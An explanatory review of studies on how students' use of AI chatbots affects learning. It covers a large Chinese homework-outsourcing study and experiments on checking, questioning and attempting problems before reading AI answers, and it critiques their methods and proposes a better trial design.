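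Nobody assigned AI at random here, so the researchers compared changes over time, a method known as difference-in-differences. For each group of students who started in the same month, they calculated:

effect = (users' score after starting − users' score before) − (never-users' score after − never-users' score before)

Suppose students who started using AI in October averaged 100 in September and 82 in March, while students who never used it went from 100 to 97 because the March exam was harder. Users fell by 18 and never-users by 3, so the estimated effect of AI use is −15. Subtracting the never-users' change removes whatever affected both groups equally. The researchers then averaged the estimates for all the starting months.

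The method assumes that, without AI, the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel. No one can observe that directly, but records from the ten months before students started using AI support it. Over that period, future users and never-users had almost identical homework times, homework marks and exam scores. Future users' average exam score was only about 0.2% higher.

After six months or so of AI use, the picture was very different:

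- Homework scores were 18% higher than the average for students not using AI.
- Average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45.
- Monthly exam scores were 20% lower.

This split can be compared with records from before AI, unlike the homework-exam gaps that Wang, Xia and Ye found in single university courses. It appears only after students start using AI, and it grows with use. Exam scores fell by about 5% among students who reported up to an hour of AI use a week, and by about 30% among those who reported five hours or more.

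The fall took about six months to reach its full size, while the one in Turkey appeared within a single 90-minute session. Strömberg and colleagues think that students who choose their own tools need time to learn how to hand homework over to them, and that gaps in knowledge build up as students use the chatbot for more of the course. The losses were largest in politics, geography and other social sciences (27%), smaller in science and maths (22%) and smallest in Chinese (9%). The strongest third of students lost more than the weakest third (24% against 16%).

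In standard deviations, the maths loss was more than four times as large in China (0.84) as in Turkey (about 0.19). Strömberg and colleagues describe their Chinese result as similar in size to the Turkish one, 20% against 17%, but these are percentages of the average mark, so they depend on how high the average is. On a hard test, where the average is low, a few lost marks can be a large percentage. Averaged over all subjects, the Chinese loss was 1.4 standard deviations, partly because averages across seven to nine subjects vary less between students than marks in one subject do.

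Losses of this size are rare in education research. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls the effect "extraordinarily large" and notes that a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria found a gain of 0.31. Months of use across every subject could plausibly have a larger effect than four sessions of maths practice, but a result this unusual needs to be replicated elsewhere before anyone relies on its exact size.

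### The 50-minute line for homework outsourcing

Strömberg and colleagues could not see what students typed into a chatbot, so they inferred homework outsourcing from the time students spent. Because students who did not use AI generally spent at least 50 minutes on an assignment, the researchers counted AI users as outsourcing if they spent less than 50 minutes and as fully outsourcing if they spent less than 45.

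| AI users | Under 50 minutes | Under 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All months since starting | 58% | 34% |
| After more than five months | 81% | 50% |

The other records fit this interpretation. Students who finished fastest had very high homework marks and very low exam scores. Their homework marks were about as high as those Chinese AI tools achieve on similar questions. As completion time rose from 45 to 50 minutes, homework marks fell and exam scores rose, as expected if those students were doing part of the work themselves.

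As with completion times on ALEKS, the cutoff can misclassify individual students. Someone who had AI explain a difficult step and then worked quickly could finish in 48 minutes and be counted as outsourcing, while Daniel could open the assignment, paste in the chatbot's answers, watch a film and submit an hour later without being counted.

Readers have also misquoted the percentages. About half of the students who had used AI for more than five months fully outsourced their homework, but Cognitive Resonance reports this as about half of all students. Many users had started more recently.

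Lost homework time alone can't explain the whole fall in exam scores. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that students saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, only 5% or 6% of their study time, yet exam scores fell by 20%. They offer two explanations. Working through problems from memory is one of the most effective ways to learn, so those hours may matter more than the rest. Students who outsource weekend homework also probably do the same with smaller weekday tasks, which the platform did not time. If so, fast homework is partly a sign of a wider habit.

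The most hopeful finding is that among students who spent 50 to 65 minutes on their homework, AI users and non-users had similar exam scores. The AI users had higher homework marks, so at least some of them were using AI on the assignments. Their exam scores had been about average before they started using AI, so they were not unusually strong students.

Some AI users in that range may not have used it for homework at all, and Strömberg and colleagues have an argument to deal with this. Suppose a share *s* of them used AI on their homework and had an average exam score of *A*, while the rest scored the same as non-users, *N*:

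average for AI users = *s* × *A* + (1 − *s*) × *N*

If that average equals *N*, then *A* must equal *N* too, however large or small *s* is. This assumes that the second group would score like non-users, which is reasonable but untested.

If AI harms learning by cutting the time students spend studying, then comparing students with equal study time hides that harm. A student who used to spend 65 minutes and now spends 55 has lost ten minutes of practice, but the comparison matches them with someone who always spent 55. Cognitive Resonance is therefore right to object that adjusting for study time erases the main finding. It was responding to Blake Richards, a Google researcher who, it reports, argued on social media roughly that AI does no harm as long as students put in the time.

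The comparison also has a selection problem. Students who keep working for an hour when a chatbot could finish the job in minutes may have watchful parents or be better at learning with AI. As Strömberg and colleagues acknowledge, equal scores at equal homework times therefore do not show that making the other students spend an hour would restore their results. Their abstract also reports "small learning losses" among users who kept up their homework time, a slightly less positive result than the comparison suggests.

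Some commentators noticed that the few AI users with the longest homework times seemed to do better than non-users. Strömberg told Cognitive Resonance by email that only 20 AI users had ever averaged 75 minutes or more, and each did so in only one month. After five months of AI use, none averaged that much, and only four students spent more than 65 minutes.

### Could something else explain the fall?

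The starting dates come from memory. Teachers told students to look up the date they registered with each AI app, but the researchers don't know whether students did. Scores did not start falling before the reported dates, as they would have if students had reported dates that were too late. Reporting dates that were too early would make the fall look more gradual than it was, but would not change its final size.

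Neither point addresses the possibility that a student remembers that their marks began to slip in the autumn and assumes they started using AI then. This error would make AI use appear to start when the decline did. Students may also have hidden their use, since teachers sent out the survey for the education bureau. But hidden users would probably appear in the records as non-users who finished their homework suspiciously fast, and the records contain hardly any such students.

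Personal trouble is another possible explanation. Illness, or parents leaving to work in another province, might lead a student both to turn to AI and to start doing badly. Demombynes raises the example of migrating parents because the children they leave behind often do much worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues answer that drops of this size almost never happened without AI. Only five students who were not using it lost more than 20% over six months, even in 2022 and 2023, when most students were non-users and had as much personal trouble as anyone else. Personal shocks could explain the average result only if they struck most of the county's students at about the time those students started using AI. As Demombynes says, shocks could still explain a small part of it.

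Henkel (2026) adds in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* that the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. Teachers wrote the monthly exams and might have changed them as more of the class used AI. Scores on the exams that were the same across the whole county, which only two of the six year groups took, fell by about 23%. The scores of students who never used AI also did not depend on how many of their classmates used it.

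The family income data look wrong. The records put about three-quarters of families below 1,000 yuan (about $140) a month, in a county whose economic output is nearly $500 a month per person. The main results compare students with their own earlier scores and do not depend on family income, but an outside check of the records would be useful.

The evidence on entrance exams is weaker than the evidence on monthly exams. Students in China take one entrance exam for senior high school, the Zhongkao, and another for university, the Gaokao. Expert panels outside the school write and mark both. In June 2025, AI users scored on average about 7% lower than non-users on each, after allowing for earlier scores. The same students' monthly exam scores were down by 14% and 11% that month.

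The widely circulated figures for the entrance exams, 24% and 18%, are much larger, but they apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years before. The World Bank article omits that condition, and Cognitive Resonance applies the figures to students overall. The gradual build-up makes sense, because entrance exams cover several years of material and recent users learned most of it without AI. But few students were using AI by mid-2023, so the estimates come from a small group that chose to start early.

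Each student takes the entrance exams once, or at most twice, so the researchers could not check whether users' and non-users' scores on them had been moving in parallel. As the "before" score, they used the last monthly exam before each student started using AI, which is a different kind of test. Two findings support this comparison. Gaokao candidates who later used AI had done just as well as the others on the 2022 Zhongkao, and the subjects with the largest losses were much the same in the monthly and entrance exams. Some loss on the entrance exams is likely, but its long-run size is uncertain.

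The learning loss may also be shrinking. After five months of AI use, it was about 25% in early 2023 and about 16% in June 2025. The same decline appeared among only the students who had started in October 2022, so it did not come from a change in who was using AI. Students or teachers may be adapting, or the tools may have become better at explaining.

### Having AI and over-relying on it

The trials estimate the effect of giving students access to AI, and the Chinese study estimates the effect of starting to use it. A school deciding whether to allow chatbots needs these estimates. But none of the studies assigned students to over-rely on AI, and the estimates average over everyone who had the tool, so they are a poor guide to whether over-reliance harms an individual student.

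In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people in the AI group reported afterwards how they had used the chatbot, which helps explain the average result.

| How people used AI | Share of the AI group | Correct on the unassisted test | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
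| Comparison group without AI | | 77% | 7% |

The score for the whole AI group is the average of its parts, weighted by their shares:

(0.61 × 65) + (0.27 × 76) + (0.12 × 89) ≈ 71%

People with access to the chatbot scored an average of 6 points below the comparison group. Those who asked for answers scored 12 points lower, while those who asked for hints scored almost the same as the comparison group. The average effect of access to the same chatbot would have been different with a different mix of users.

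The third row shows why these gaps are not simply effects of use. People who ignored the chatbot had much the same experience as the comparison group, yet scored 12 points higher, probably because people who ignore a free source of answers are more able or determined to begin with. If so, people who asked for answers may have been less able or determined, and some of their shortfall would have appeared without AI. The groups did not differ significantly on the test beforehand, but that test had only three easy questions and could not have detected much. Contractor and Reyes's comparison of different kinds of user and the 50-minute line have the same weakness.

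Researchers can adjust for students who have access to a tool but never use it. In the Middlebury trial, about two-thirds of the students with access used ChatGPT, so Contractor and Reyes divided the 6.7-point gain by that share to estimate a gain of about 10 points for students who used it because they had access. This estimate still averages good and bad use together.

To measure the effect of over-reliance itself, researchers would have to randomly assign students to different ways of using the same tool, then check the logs to see whether they followed the assignment. Bastani and colleagues came closest, with one chatbot that gave answers and another that gave hints. Contractor and Reyes also cite an experiment in which students with guided AI study did better than students with unguided access. Both experiments assigned the conditions that encourage over-reliance, not the behaviour,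 since a determined student can still get the answer from a hint-giving tutor by asking for one hint after another.

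## Whether evaluating AI output protects learning

Students who question a chatbot's answers tend to score higher on later tests than students who accept them. If the questioning causes the difference, teachers could allow AI and train students to evaluate its answers. If the difference arises because students who already know more also question more, such training might change little.

Researchers often combine several behaviours under a label such as "critical use", but three of them give students different kinds of practice:

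- Checking for errors: the student tests whether the output is right, for example by looking up a date or running the code.
- Asking for explanations: the student asks the AI why an answer is right or how a method works.
- Attempting first: the student works on the problem before seeing any AI output.

Amira had a chatbot write her history essay and then verified every date and quotation, but she never attempted the essay herself. In Hossain and Nawmi's survey, checking AI output was nearly unrelated to outsourcing work to AI.

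### Why judging an answer might teach, and why it might not

To judge an answer properly, a student has to apply the knowledge that the exercise should teach. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, when the only trial studied trained athletes. An AI tool might correctly call the evidence insufficient, but someone who accepts that verdict learns only about one drink, while checking whether the trial studied the people in the claim is practice in a rule that works on any topic. Trattner counts a sincere but failed check as equally good practice because his theory assumes that a correct explanation follows every claim, which a student checking a chatbot's essay at home doesn't get.

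The opposing case is that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. A student reading a finished proof has to confirm that each step follows from the last, but doesn't have to find the steps. If the proof is clear and the student finds no fault in it, they may also come away believing they could have written it.

Judging AI output can also require knowledge that a beginner lacks. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, argues that some checks in mathematics are easy, while others demand almost as much competence as doing the work. For example, a student can check an integral by differentiating the answer, which is a routine procedure. Checking a mathematical model of an epidemic requires knowing which assumptions are reasonable, and a student who knows that could probably have built much of the model. Osano therefore recommends that students construct work themselves before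 they delegate it, and delegate only what they can verify. The paper leaves open whether learning mathematics requires this order or whether teachers have just always taught it that way.

Another approach is to have an expert check the AI output. In an experiment reported in *Verified, not generated* (2026), a teaching assistant checked AI-generated podcasts and study guides before economics students received them. Interviews and feedback from 36 students suggested that labelling the material as checked encouraged them to use it, and that they still scrutinized it themselves. The average effect on exam marks did not hold up when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring students from the earlier cohort.

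Accurate AI may also remove the reason to check. Trattner models a person's estimate of an assistant's reliability as a weighted average:

estimated reliability = (*k* × stated reliability + answers that proved right) ÷ (*k* + answers seen)

The weight *k* is the number of the assistant's answers a person would have to see for that experience to count as much as what they have heard about it. Suppose a teacher tells a student that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and the student gives this as much weight as 10 answers. After 20 answers that all prove right, the student's estimate is (10 × 0.8 + 20) ÷ 30 = 0.93. Trattner assumes that people check less as this estimate rises, so a warning that AI makes mistakes loses its effect unless students encounter mistakes. The exception is a task that nobody can complete without checking, such as choosing which change to the sports-drink trial would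 change the verdict. Trattner has only simulated these effects, so they remain predictions.

### Supporting or replacing reasoning in a proof course

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied 153 students in a mathematical proof course at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. The students had two AI tools: a chatbot and a homework-feedback tool. They could ask the chatbot questions at any time, and it was instructed to give hints and avoid complete steps. The feedback tool commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt.

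Chen and colleagues randomly gave about half the students both tools after the first midterm and the rest after the second. While only the early group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher than the other group's, after adjusting for earlier homework. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group scored 2.47 points lower, after adjusting for the first. That difference could be chance, since the plausible range runs from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 points higher. The trial therefore detected no exam gain, and the range includes larger losses than gains. Both groups could use other outside resources for homework, so the trial measured the effect of adding these two tools to whatever students already had.

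Once everyone had access, students chose how much to use each tool. Every additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the third midterm, after adjusting for the second midterm and self-efficacy. Requests for homework feedback were associated with slightly higher scores, but this could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues think the chatbot probably let students obtain proof steps without practising how to find them, whereas the feedback tool responded to reasoning they had already done.

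Two of the conversations illustrate the difference. One student asked the chatbot to solve a problem about remainders and said they would try to make sense of the solution. The chatbot gave a formula and suggested verifying it, and the student replied, "Could you do the next step". The formula was wrong because the chatbot had swapped two of the given numbers. Another student presented a full attempt at counting the five-card hands with exactly two jacks. The method left out hands in which two of the other cards have the same rank, but the chatbot suggested that the method counted some hands twice. The student answered, "I am not sure". Even after attempting the problem first, this student couldn't evaluate the chatbot's diagnosis.

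The link between messages and exam scores does not show that the chatbot caused the lower scores. Less confident students used both tools more. Each additional point on a seven-point self-efficacy scale was associated with about 39% fewer messages, after adjusting for second midterm scores. A student who began to struggle after that midterm would probably have sent more messages and also done worse on the third, and neither adjustment would capture this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates do not establish that the two tools have different effects. Their recommendation against using open-ended chatbots as tutors therefore goes beyond their evidence.

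### Six ways of using AI while learning to code

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) compared ways of using AI in a trial with 52 mostly junior software developers. They completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code.

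The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| How the developers used AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
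| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, and the 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33%. People who asked for explanations tended to score well, even if they had the AI write their code. Those who asked the AI to verify their code scored lowest, perhaps because they handed over the checking too. A survey question such as "Do you verify your work when using AI?" could group them with students who check their work themselves.

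These groups are far too small to rank the six patterns, and Anthropic makes no causal claim about them. In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the blogger jenniferplusplus suggests that something about the participants may have influenced both how they used AI and how they scored. For example, the four people who began with questions and then gave up may have found the tasks harder than the seven who kept writing their own code.

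jenniferplusplus also argues that the trial can't show whether AI impairs learning at all. The group without AI had no code completion, a standard tool that fills in syntax, and in pilot tests people without AI kept running out of time because of syntax problems. The trial therefore compared AI with unusually poor working conditions. This makes it hard to say what the AI itself did, but poor tools don't obviously explain the result, since the group that had them scored higher. One possibility is that struggling with errors taught them something, which is also the researchers' explanation. Her objection about timing is stronger. The quiz came minutes after the coding tasks, so it says little about what anyone remembered later.

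Goedecke notes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that about half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the AI's code by hand, and they scored as badly as those who pasted it. Retyping takes time and effort, but it doesn't require any of the thinking that the quiz tested. He also questions the choice of GPT-4o, which was already an old model at the time of the study.

### How prior knowledge could explain the difference

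Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of the same question, *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*. They taught 318 university students introductory game theory or Python in a single session. About two-thirds could use GPT-4o while studying and doing an assignment, but nobody could use it in the exam. "Background" in the title means a student's prior knowledge and the ranking of their university. The study did not measure family background.

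Using the chat logs, Yi and colleagues sorted the students who had AI access into five groups:

| Main behaviour | Game theory students | Python students |
|---|---|---|
| Did not use AI | 33 | 5 |
| Copied AI answers with little thought | 47 | 28 |
| Attempted the problem first | 47 | 16 |
| Verified the AI's answers | 7 | 5 |
| Corrected the AI's errors | 24 | 0 |

Students who showed one of the last three behaviours scored higher than those without AI access, while those who copied gained little or nothing. However, only 12 students in the study mainly verified answers, and Yi and colleagues counted follow-up questions asked to understand a solution as verification. The study therefore can't separate checking answers from asking for explanations.

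Students have to know enough to recognise an error before they can correct it, so the error-correction group's high scores may reflect what they already understood. Nobody in the Python course fell into this group, because the AI's Python answers were almost always right.

Students who knew more at the start were also more likely to attempt problems and to verify or correct AI output. When Yi and colleagues adjusted for these behaviours, the link between prior knowledge and exam scores shrank by 19% in game theory and 32% in Python. The behaviours may explain that part of the link, or they may just be another sign of how much a student knows.

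An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose 100 strong students score 80 on a test and 100 weak students score 50, and checking AI output has no effect on either group. If 60% of the strong students check but only 20% of the weak students do, there are 80 checkers, of whom 60 are strong, and 120 non-checkers, of whom 40 are strong. The averages are:

- Checkers: (60 × 80 + 20 × 50) ÷ 80 = 72.5
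- Non-checkers: (40 × 80 + 80 × 50) ÷ 120 = 60

Suppose checking AI output has no effect on learning, but checkers score 12.5 points higher than non-checkers because more of them were strong students to begin with. How much it helps to adjust for an earlier test depends on how accurate that test is. If it misclassifies a quarter of the strong students as weak and a quarter of the weak students as strong, checkers still outscore non-checkers by 9 points in one group and about 11 in the other. Motivation can also create a misleading gap, since students who care about a subject may both check more and study more.

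The same problem affects other comparisons based on how students chose to use AI, such as the comparison by homework time in China. In a climate-change experiment, *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), students who questioned and verified the AI more also learned more. Students who used the AI also improved more than those who did the same inquiry without it. But the AI asked questions instead of giving answers, and students received a briefing on verifying its output, so the group comparison can't show which of these helped.

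In the October 2026 version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes separate AI users who mainly had the chatbot do the work from those who also worked with it. The first group gained least a week later, but it included only 9% of AI users, or about seven students.

### Experiments that assign the questioning

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by deciding at random who questions the output. In *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026) randomized who checked ChatGPT's answers among 220 students in an algorithms course at Purdue University. Each of six homework assignments had four exercises, and everyone solved the first three. For the fourth and hardest, half the students solved the problem while the others had ChatGPT solve it, then graded its answer and explained any errors. The groups swapped roles after three assignments. Dickey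 and colleagues chose problems that ChatGPT reliably got wrong.

Students got higher homework marks when they evaluated AI output than when they solved problems. Most of the difference came in the second half of the course, when the averages were 6.7 and 4.2 out of 10. The two tasks had different marking criteria, so the higher marks do not show that evaluators understood more. On the midterm, students who had been evaluating averaged 60.7 out of 101, and those who had been solving averaged 61.8.

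The difference could be due to chance, but the plausible range runs from 4.8 points lower for evaluators to 2.6 points higher. The lower end is about a third of a standard deviation, a loss a teacher would care about. Dickey and colleagues warn that their result does not prove the two activities equivalent. They also assigned whole study groups, and the range would probably be wider if it accounted for group members influencing one another.

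Two exam questions, one on the midterm and one on the final, closely matched homework exercises that some students had solved and others had evaluated. Most students in both groups scored zero on the midterm question, so it could not show a difference between them. On the final, students who had evaluated the matching exercise averaged 5.4 out of 15 and those who had solved it averaged 5.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

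The evaluators still solved three of the four exercises, and the other was worth only 10 of the 100 marks. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a teacher can replace a little problem-solving with evaluation without greatly harming learning. It does not show that evaluation protects learning, because it had no comparison group that simply accepted ChatGPT's answers.

The case for evaluation rests partly on earlier experiments, cited by Dickey and colleagues, in which students understood concepts better after studying incorrect solutions. The benefit was clearest when prompts asked students to explain what mattered in those solutions. The algorithms students had to explain ChatGPT's errors but did not have to fix them. Dickey and colleagues suggest that future assignments also ask for a corrected solution.

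For explanations, the most careful evidence comes from Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*. They recruited 400 American adults who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem, and had them attempt three similar problems. After each attempt, participants saw one of the following:

- the correct answer
- the answer with a standard explanation
- the answer with the standard explanation and an AI explanation of their own mistake
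- questions from an AI tutor that guided them to correct the mistake themselves

Explaining people's own mistakes to them helped no more than giving them standard explanations. The three groups that received explanations, including the tutored group, felt better prepared and rated the feedback as more effective than the group that saw only the answer, but their test scores were not reliably higher. This fits the worry that explanations can create a false sense of mastery.

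The tutored participants corrected 64% of their mistakes. On questions that tested the skills they had practised, they scored 9 percentage points higher than those who read explanations, a gain of 0.24 standard deviations that was barely statistically significant. They did no better on related skills. They spent 13.3 minutes on the session, compared with about 7 for the others, so extra practice time could explain the gain. The test followed immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the gain lasted.

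Trattner describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. Participants learned from an AI's explanation when it came without a recommendation, so they had to work out the answer themselves. Those who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation together learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right.

The evidence is better for attempting a problem first, although the benefit also depends on what follows the attempt. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, summarises a maths experiment in which some participants tried each problem before seeing the answer and others saw the answer first.

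| With standard AI explanations | Correct in practice | Correct on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the answer first | 85% to 90% | 50% to 55% |
| Tried the problem first | 35% to 40% | 65% to 70% |

People who saw the answer first did far better in practice but worse on the test than those who tried first. Among those who tried first, people who then read an explanation did better on the test than people who saw only the answer, unlike in the experiment by Asher and colleagues. The two experiments used different problems and explanations, so explanations may help with some material but not other material.

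### A design that would identify the cause

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a trial for people learning to judge claims with AI. One group would see the AI's verdict first. Another would see the evidence and record a judgement before seeing the verdict. A third would practise without AI, and a fourth would do something unrelated. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. Comparing the AI groups with the third group would show what people lose by practising with AI rather than unaided, and comparing them with the fourth would show whether practising with AI teaches anything.

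Chen and colleagues propose comparing a chatbot that gives answers, a chatbot that gives hints, and feedback on students' own attempts. The comparison would show which tool works best, but students could still use each tool differently.

Researchers could find out which behaviour helps by giving every student the same problems and AI answers, and varying only what students have to do with the answers.

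| Group | Before seeing the AI's answer | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Read the problem | Read the answer |
| Check | Read the problem | Mark each step right or wrong and say why |
| Ask | Read the problem | Ask the AI to explain the steps |
| Attempt | Write a solution | Read the answer |
| Solve alone | Write a solution | See a correct answer from the teacher, with no AI |

With random assignment, comparing Check with Accept would show whether evaluating output protects learning, and comparing Check with Solve alone would show how much less students learn by evaluating output than by working alone. As in a planted-error test, some of the AI's answers should be wrong and others right.

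The groups would also need equal time, or researchers could mistake the effect of longer study for the effect of checking. Researchers should compare everyone assigned to each group, including students who ignored the instructions. Dropping the students who didn't check would leave the more motivated ones in the Check group, so the groups would differ in motivation, which random assignment prevents. Testing students' knowledge beforehand would make the comparisons more precise and let researchers see whether beginners benefit less from checking.

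The main obstacle is sample size. Researchers need about 390 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, or nearly 2,000 students for a five-group study. Asher and colleagues had about 100 students per group, and Yi and colleagues had 12 students who mainly verified AI output.

Aysa Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that hardly any research connects records of how people use AI with later tests of what they can do alone. A trial that kept its chat logs and tested students again weeks later would make that connection.

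Students may also stop questioning AI output when nobody requires them to. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot, in which the typical student used it in only 17% of the sessions where they made mistakes. The trial with the Check and Attempt groups should therefore end with a period in which students use AI however they like, with logs recording whether each group keeps up its habit.
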